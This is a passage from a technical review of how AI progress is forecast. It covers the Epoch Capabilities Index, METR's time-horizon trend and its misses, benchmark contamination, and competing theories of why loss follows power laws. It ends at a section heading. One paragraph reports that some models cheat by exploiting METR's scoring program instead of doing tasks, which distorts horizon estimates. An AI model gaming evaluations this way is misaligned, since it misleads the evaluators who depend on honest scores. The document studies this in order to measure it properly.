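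True item response models use the result on each question, but this model uses average scores because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also likely too high, since most models score near zero on them.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses this model for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A single number per model fits the scores reasonably well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite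 pattern. Ho and colleagues also found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, roughly four months of progress at the rate they measured. These differences in specialty can therefore matter more than the overall score when choosing between leading models.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI reports a rise since September 2024 of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for other models. The size of the speed-up depends on where one divides the data. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for finding breaks in the trend on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

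Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence. It fits eight types of curve to early data and scores their predictions of later data up to a year ahead. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined math score. The fourth, a set of coding problems that allows five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and math, where a computer can check the answers, so the speedup may not extend to other work.

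How would a forecaster using the index have done? Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models spread, and found that it slightly underestimated the next year. They picked that date to be as unfavorable as possible. Over a longer period the miss is much larger. Extending Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives about 144 points, and the best model by then, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. That gap of 18 or 19 points is almost as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. (This check uses some hindsight, because Epoch AI decided afterwards which models belong on which line.)

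Epoch AI has also published a forecast in which its trend reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next model to set a record. The width of the interval equals about eight or nine months of progress. It accounts for noise in the scores and the scatter of models around the trend line, but it assumes that the line stays straight. If the trend changes, scores can fall outside the interval. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7, while the interval around the trend for non-reasoning models ended at about 139.

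### Contamination and post-training

All of these methods assume that a benchmark score means the same thing for the models in the fit and the model in the forecast. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, breaks that assumption. Suppose that B-2 in the invented example had seen some of the math questions and scored 65% in math instead of 50%. Its S would rise by 2/3·15 = 10, and its predicted log-odds on the harder task would rise by 1. The forecast would then go from 62% to 82%, although B-2's real ability had not changed.

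If the harder task itself leaked, the forecast would instead be too low. Contamination that affects every model equally does less damage, because the fitted constants absorb much of it. It is most serious when it differs between the models used in the fit and the models being forecast. Capability boundaries are especially vulnerable because they depend on the highest scores, which are more likely to come from contaminated models. Ruan and colleagues list contamination as something their method doesn't account for.

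Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a math competition, by comparing models released before and after the problems came out. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older test. Among 90 models, the later ones beat their predictions by more than the earlier ones did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This method can't rule out modest contamination, and it can't detect leaks from MATH-500, which was public before any of the models came out.

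Post-training causes a similar problem even when no test questions have leaked. Zhang and colleagues found that base models are close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on hard MATH problems and IFEval. A relation fitted to base models can therefore hold for released models on knowledge questions but fail on math. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can make scores look more predictable while making it harder to separate the effect of compute from that of release date. A good fit to past scores may then partly reflect how developers prepared their models for the tests.

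Zhang and colleagues refit the boundary when too many new models exceed it. This corrects later forecasts, but the problem can be detected only after models trained with the new recipe have been released and tested.

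## What does the length of tasks AI can complete say about future models?

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, so it can be used to forecast when models will complete software tasks that take a person a month. An index built from benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI's, can rank models and track how fast the best one improves, but readers can't tell from a forecast of 170 points which tasks a model will complete.

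### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data files by a rule the solver must infer from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

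Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model, equipped with tools, then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted the curve

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

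where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability boundary. The fit finds h and β. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for an 80% chance gives an 80% horizon of h · (1/4)^(1/β).

For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.9, the formula predicts a 78% chance of success on a 15-minute task, a 22% chance on a four-hour task, and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

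The last step is to fit a straight line to ln h against release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that the method does not build in exponential growth, because each horizon is estimated without using release dates.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any one model's horizon because the errors are largely shared. An unusually easy set of tasks, for example, raises every model's horizon. If it multiplies every horizon h by the same factor k, then ln(kh) = ln k + ln h, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised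 the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would look too short relative to the others, which could change the slope.

A horizon measures the difficulty of the work an AI can complete, though people often misread it as the time the AI can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues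 timed work on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it.

### Why the doubling time keeps changing

METR has published several doubling times, and they imply very different futures.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
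| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the difference comes from the starting date. By late 2025, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The horizon grew faster in the later years, so including the slower early years makes the estimated doubling time longer.

The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raises the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. These changes make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly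 different trend. The slope is thus more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to errors in timing them, which have little effect on it.

The faster trends are also based on few models. Kwa and colleagues fitted their 2024 and 2025 trend to only seven leading models and said they had little confidence in it. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day doubling time and none for the 89-day one.

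### How the 2025 trend did as a forecast

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is a convenient starting point. Its horizon was 56 minutes on the original tasks and 60 minutes on the revised ones. The table projects those figures forward with a 207-day doubling time and compares the projections with METR's later measurements. METR's 95% intervals are in brackets where it gave them.

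| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, original tasks | Measured | Forecast, revised tasks | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 97 min | 138 min (68–281) | 104 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 140 min | 289 min (110–1,268) | 150 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | – | – | 191 min | 719 min |

A trend of one doubling every 207 days gives a time horizon of about 3.2 hours for February 2026. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly four times as long. On that trend, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027, about 13 months later than it did.

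The miss built up gradually, and for most of 2025 it was hard to tell from noise. On the original tasks, the forecasts for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 fall inside METR's intervals. On the revised tasks they fall just below them. Even that narrow failure is uncertain, because in March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by making their curves too shallow. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%, which could be enough to put both forecasts back inside. (The January figures in the table predate it, while the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.)

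The result for Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss, though its estimated time horizon is uncertain. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. Also correcting for noise in the task lengths lowers the estimate on private tasks to between 5 and 6 hours, depending on the curve used.

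The forecast's starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, is also uncertain, and any error in it carries through to the forecast. The score's interval on the revised tasks runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which turns the forecast of 3.2 hours into a range from 1.7 to 5.6 hours. The top of that range just meets the lowest estimates for Opus 4.6. But for the two to agree this way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score must have been too low and Opus 4.6's too high. The errors are largely shared, so a set of tasks that overstated one model's ability would probably have overstated the other's.

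A forecaster in early 2025 could have done better with the same data by using only the 2024 models, for which Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days. That gives 5.4 hours for February 2026, still less than half the measured value but a much smaller miss. The 131-day and 89-day doubling times give 6.2 and 14.8 hours, but they don't count as a backtest because METR fitted them in January 2026, using models released during the year they would be forecasting. Whether anyone had grounds to expect the faster trend beforehand is discussed later.

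The choice of trend matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and got a central date of mid-2029 with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the trend of 2024 and 2025 continued instead, they put half the probability in 2027 or earlier. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, a month is 3.8 doublings away, which would be reached in January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, June 2027 at 131 days and April 2028 at 207 days. They warned that their interval left out changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which together made up most of their uncertainty. Leaving these out made the interval narrow, and the trend did later change.

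### Too few long tasks

No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, few failures remain for locating the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the estimate of that length, h, depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6. It altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.9, the formula gives a one-minute task less than a 0.3% chance of failure. Real models fail trivial tasks more often than that, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures steepens the curve, and in METR's experiment the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two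 hours. For models in the middle of the range, the effect is small because failures on longer tasks constrain the curve.

With other reasonable curves, the estimated 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was up to 35% lower and the 80% horizon up to twice as high. METR also found that using one slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than its standard method of using a separate slope for each model.

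The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have lengths based on timing people who completed them, and the other 26 have estimated lengths. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the measured horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's result by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the size of the error is very uncertain.

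In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, gives the estimate as "at least 16 hours" (interval 8.5 to 55 hours) and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

Cheating has made these estimates even less reliable. Some models exploit the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR flags suspicious runs and has several people review them. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. On the long tasks, counting a few runs as successes instead of failures can remove most of the evidence that the model has a limit. The fitted curve then crosses the 50% success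 rate far beyond the data, and 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task.

This ceiling also causes trouble for backtests. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, proposes fitting the trend only to models released before a chosen date and comparing it with later ones. This is the right design, but the study follows the rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours. That rule removes the later models most likely to have beaten the forecast, so a trend that was too slow could still appear to pass.

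Adding longer tasks would not necessarily extend METR's straight trend line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates each task's difficulty for AI separately from the time it takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes the two are almost unrelated, so a model's rise from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller gain in ability than its rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Curves that include this flat stretch, where difficulty barely changes with length, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. There could be similar flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, which would make steady improvement look like a leap or a stall. The paper also found that METR's published horizons are almost the same as a rescaled general ability score. METR's line may therefore be a better guide to how fast models' ability on these tasks is growing than to the length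 of tasks they can complete.

### Longer tasks and messier work

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presents new evaluations of public models, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

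Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness, for example whether the task was novel or its environment kept changing, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Models improved about equally fast on messier and less messy tasks, which would mean that messy work lags by a roughly constant factor and that the doubling time still applies to it. However, all of those tasks were scored automatically, and the messiest real work isn't, so the pattern may not hold there.

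In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam disputes the doubling time itself. He argues that the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's chart predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. If the pattern lasts, forecasts of real work will need their own, slower trend, because a fixed discount on METR's horizons would become less accurate every month.

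Other evidence points toward faster progress. Kwa and colleagues had named the automation of AI research as one development that could speed up the trend, and slower growth in compute as one that could slow it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Forecasters can't easily check that conclusion or build it into a trend line, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

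## Why does loss fall smoothly while single skills arrive in steps?

A scaling law can stay accurate for years without explaining why loss follows a power law. A forecaster who relies on one can't say what would make the curve bend, or what a model learns as its loss falls. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They list possible causes, including power laws in the tasks that make up language and overlap between features inside the network, and say the architecture and training algorithm may also matter. For a forecaster, the main difference between these explanations is whether a larger model gains new skills one at a time or gets slightly better at everything.

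### Learning skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account in which skills arrive one at a time. They suppose that predicting text draws on many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. In their account, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. The frequency with which each skill is needed falls off as a power law, much as word frequencies do.

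Rank the skills from most to least used. The chance that a random token calls for skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose that each token calls for one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount Δ. After a model has learned the first n skills, its excess loss is

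L_n − L_∞ = Δ · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ Δ · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

Here L_∞ is the loss of a model with every skill, which plays the same role as E in the scaling laws. The last step replaces the sum with an integral, since the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. The excess loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills. With α = 0.5, a model needs four times as many skills to halve it:

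| Skills learned | Tokens that call for a missing skill | Use of the next skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1 token in 2,700 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 1 token in 21,000 |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | 1 token in 167,000 |

Each skill arrives all at once, but total loss appears to fall smoothly because each skill lowers it only slightly. In this example, the 101st skill removes about 0.5% of the remaining excess loss, and the 1,601st removes about 0.03%.

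Relating the number of skills learned to parameters or data takes further assumptions. If every skill needs the same number of parameters, a model with four times as many parameters learns four times as many skills, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If a model must see a fixed number of examples of each skill, learning 400 skills instead of 100 takes eight times as much text, because the 400th skill is needed an eighth as often as the 100th. The excess loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), which is D^(−1/3) here. Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for training steps by assuming that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

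*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this model to runs that repeat the same text. Another pass over a corpus adds no new rare skills, so the number of skills depends on both parameters and the amount of distinct text. This may explain why the Chinchilla law did badly on runs with repeated text. The derivation doesn't determine the exact joint formula, so forecasters still have to fit one. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the same model to examine whether an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should also scale better.

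### How well does the list of skills fit real models?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data built to fit it. They made 500 small puzzles, and the task in each was to determine whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In networks with 10 to 500 hidden units, the average loss followed the predicted power laws, while the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. So the mechanism can produce a scaling law if the data have the right structure.

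Michaud and colleagues have weaker evidence that language has this structure. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the embedding table). The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because most tokens require several skills. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because small enough steps can add up to any smooth decline. They say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth process might be a simpler description. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

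To count skills directly, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, the direction in which training would push the weights. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that two tokens belong to the same skill if the model uses the same part of the network to predict both. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. When they plotted group size against rank on logarithmic axes, the slope was about −1.24. The mean loss of the Pythia models fell with parameter count at an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08. The difference is within the uncertainty of 0.2 or more that they gave for their measured slope.

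This agreement isn't much use to a forecaster. A slope of −1.24 means α = 0.24, and at that value a model needs 18 times as many parameters to halve its excess loss. At α = 0.083 it needs about 4,200 times as many.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also points out that the groups often don't correspond to skills a person would recognize, and that the model treats skills as independent even though some build on others.

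### When each token is learned

If skills arrive in steps, the loss on single tokens should show it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for the steps in more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, math and code. They followed the loss on each token of a fixed validation set and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

ℓ_i(t) = final level + Δ_i · [1 − σ(λ_i · (t − τ_i))]

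For token i, Δ_i is the size of the drop in loss, λ_i is its sharpness, and τ_i is its midpoint, called the token's learning time. The fit also allows a token's loss to rise, because models sometimes forget.

They then tried to rebuild the aggregate curve from the learning times alone by averaging all the drops into one standard shape, placing a copy at each token's learning time, and adding up the copies. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the result closely matched the actual rate at which the validation loss fell. The method also worked across data size, in 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and across model size, in 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. In much smaller models, with various data mixtures and tokenizers, the R² between the rebuilt and actual rates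 was between 0.955 and 0.988.

The drops looked much the same in web text, math, code and the other categories, with each category's median drop within 5% of the overall median. They differed mainly in timing. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the distribution of learning times was close to a power law.

The match between the curves is less surprising than it sounds. Good fits to every token will add up to a good fit to the average, and if the drops are short compared with the spread of learning times, their exact shape hardly matters. The reconstruction also uses learning times that Wang and colleagues measured after the fact, so it explains the loss curve but doesn't forecast it. The shortness of the drops is more informative. Wang and colleagues also show examples from three runs with different random seeds, in which the loss on a given token fell at a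 similar time in each run. Timing therefore seems to depend mainly on the token, which partly addresses the concern about noise in the Pythia comparison.

Learning gradually from easy to hard produces a power law only if the data also has a suitable mix of easy and hard material. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic expressions of lengths 1 to 10, with equal shares of each length. The models learned short expressions first and long ones last, as expected, but the total loss fell in nearly a straight line rather than a power law.

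They also used a reference model to find texts with many tokens that it learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then gave those texts more weight during the same interval of another run. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This is some evidence that learning times measured in one run are useful in another run on similar data.

Despite these results, a token may depend on several skills. An S-shaped curve has only one drop, so fitting it to a token whose loss falls in several stages captures the largest drop and treats the others as noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy only after the model has learned every regularity needed to predict it, so its learning time is when the model learns the last one.

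### Overlap between stored features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain the power law without a list of skills. They trained a toy network to compress an input with n possible features into a much smaller number of dimensions, m, and then reconstruct it. Some features occur more often than others. They controlled how many features the network stored by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights.

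Under weak superposition, the network stores the most frequent features separately and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−s), and s is greater than 1, the loss falls as m^(−(s−1)). This is the same sum as in the quantization model, with s = α + 1. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

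Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, but in directions that overlap. When one feature is present, the network also picks up a false trace of the others, and the size of each trace depends on the overlap between the two directions. There is a geometric limit on how small the overlaps can be. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√[(ν − m) / (m · (ν − 1))]

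which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. The toy model's loss depends on squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m. For 50,000 features, the limit on the squared overlap is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000, so doubling the width halves the error. This holds for many different frequency distributions. For very skewed ones, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(s − 1), a rule they observed but could not derive.

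They tested this on four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the model's output matrix as the direction that represents it. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model family and test text, the loss fell with width at an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from two results: loss fell with parameter count at an exponent of 0.35, and parameter count grew as m^2.52.

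Both estimates are close to the predicted value of 1 but fall short of it by about twice the stated error. The toy network has no transformer layers, and real models lose accuracy in processing the text as well as in storing it. Liu and colleagues point out that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth. If the loss in smaller models fell because of width, a law fitted to them may give the wrong slope for deeper ones. A forecaster could look for this shift toward depth in published model sizes before its effect appeared in the loss.

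*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training steps. A toy "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" that handles 1,024 features. When the student has room for all of them, it learns the features one after another, most frequent first. Its loss falls as t^(−(a+2b−1)/a), where t is training time, a sets how fast feature frequencies fall, and b sets how fast the features' importance falls. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the loss falls as about t^(−0.09).

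When the student has fewer dimensions than there are features, a random projection mixes frequent and rare features. The student then improves on all of them in parallel, and the exponent is about 1 regardless of a and b. The narrow student learns faster in the middle of training but levels off at a higher loss. Chen and colleagues can't yet explain why the exponent is about 1. They also fixed the projection in advance, while a language model learns its own.

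### Exponents from the text itself

Forecasters can't get the exponent from the quantization model in advance, because nobody has a reliable way to count skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two measurable quantities instead. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. They assume that the remaining uncertainty falls toward its limit as n^(−γ) for a context of n tokens. The second is the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which they assume falls as n^(−β).

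With P tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise, so n^(−β) must be at least about P^(−1/2). The longest usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, the excess loss depends only on what lies beyond it, and falls as

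P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Doubling the text lengthens the usable context by about 48% and lowers the excess loss by about 12%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

These predictions agreed with models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch. The confidence intervals overlapped for up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and for all 8 on the WikiText curve. Because the method has no parameters fitted to the scaling curve, this is a stronger test than a good fit would be. But they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, including some that were not transformers, rather than from the text alone, because counting every possible context would take far too much data.

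The tests covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. If the theory is right, the loss exponent could change once there is enough training text for models to use longer contexts. The method gives the loss exponent but not the level of the loss, because architectures with the same exponent can differ in the constant that multiplies it.

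Other derivations start from similar facts about language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts with word frequencies, derives how vocabulary grows with text length, then how a text's total information content grows, and finally the scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the construction highly stylized. In an earlier analysis, *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Maloney, Roberts and Sully present a model in which the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. When the data's power law ends, the loss in their model levels off, which is a reason for caution when extending a straight line.

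### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | What a larger or longer run adds | What sets the exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization model | The next skill on the list | How fast skill frequencies fall |
| Strong superposition | Less interference between features the model already stores | Mostly geometry, whatever the data |
| Language statistics | A longer usable context | How fast uncertainty and correlations fall with distance |

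The sharpest conflict is over whether models learn in order or in parallel. Token-level data support learning in order. Wang and colleagues found that models learned books, papers and general web text earliest on average, then math, then reasoning problems and code. The models also learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context before those that need a long one. Cagnetta and colleagues would also expect this effect of context length.

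This doesn't rule out superposition, because tokens are not features. Interference could fall for all features at once, while each token's loss drops only when the interference is low enough for the right token to score highest. None of these works tests that possibility.

Changing the data while keeping the model fixed separates the accounts better. In the quantization model, the exponent should change when the frequencies of skills change, while under strong superposition it should mostly stay the same. The arithmetic experiment, in which an even mix of difficulties removed the power law, supports a role for the data, and so do the different exponents for TinyStories and WikiText. In support of superposition, Liu and colleagues fitted a single exponent to four model families and several test texts. The accounts may describe different kinds of scaling, with the text setting how loss falls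 with data and geometry setting how it falls with width. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which the loss followed a power law although the data, such as random walks on graphs, had no explicit power law, so a power law in the loss is weak evidence for any one cause.

Measured exponents could distinguish between the accounts, but only if researchers calculate them in the same way. Michaud and colleagues got 0.083 by fitting the whole loss, although their theory concerns the loss above its floor. That exponent implies a slope of −1.08 for the sizes of their groups of tokens, while the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, which is for the loss above a floor, implies −1.35. Their measured slope of −1.24 is within 0.2 of both, so it can't be used to choose between them. A cleaner test would measure the parameter exponent and the data exponent on the same text. In the quantization model,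 the data exponent must equal α/(α+1), where α is the parameter exponent, so a parameter exponent of 0.35 would require a data exponent of 0.26. The superposition account doesn't require this relation.

### What the total leaves out

Suppose that the quantization model is exactly right, and that a language model learns to close brackets as its 101st skill and to add three-digit numbers as its 1,601st. If text instead called for addition as often as it had called for closing brackets, and vice versa, the model would learn addition 101st and closing brackets 1,601st. The loss curve would be identical, with excess loss after n skills still proportional to n^(−α), because it depends on how often the model uses each skill and how much loss that skill saves, not on which skill it is.

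The argument holds even if skills aren't discrete. In the reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, the aggregate curve depends on how many tokens have each learning time, not on which tokens they are. A loss curve can therefore show the rate of learning, and an accurate scaling law can extend that rate to a larger run, but neither can identify which skill comes next. GPT-3's loss could have followed the same path if three-digit addition had jumped at a much smaller model size and another skill had jumped in its place.

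A single benchmark task can require many skills. Michaud and colleagues suggest that scores rise gradually when those skills are spread along the list, and jump when the task depends on one skill or on several close together. But if a task needs skills 50, 200 and 400 together, the model can't do it until it learns skill 400, and progress on the other two may never show in the score.

They also suggest recovering the labels by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. If a model has just learned the skills needed for one token in a million, it should learn a skill needed for one token in ten million after about ten times as much text. This frequency is hard to measure because a program can count how often a word occurs, but not how often the ability to add would make the next token more predictable. The estimate also assumes that every skill takes the same number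 of examples and that no skill depends on another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites work that found explicit dependencies between skills, and a skill that depends on a rarer one would be learned later than its own frequency implies.

The average losses on code, rare tokens and long contexts show roughly the order in which skills arrive, but they are too coarse to show when a single skill arrives. The loss on tokens that need a particular skill is specific enough, but it drops when the skill arrives, so it gives no advance warning. An earlier warning would have to come from how often the training text requires the skill, or from some part of the network that changes before the loss drops.

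## Can the shape of the loss around a model's weights mark stages of learning?

Two networks with the same loss can respond differently to small changes in their weights. In one, almost any change makes the predictions worse, while in the other, large groups of weights can shift together without any effect. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this difference. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The LLC could help forecasters because it can change while the loss curve stays smooth, and because they don't need to know in advance which skill or attention head to watch.

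### Volume near the trained weights

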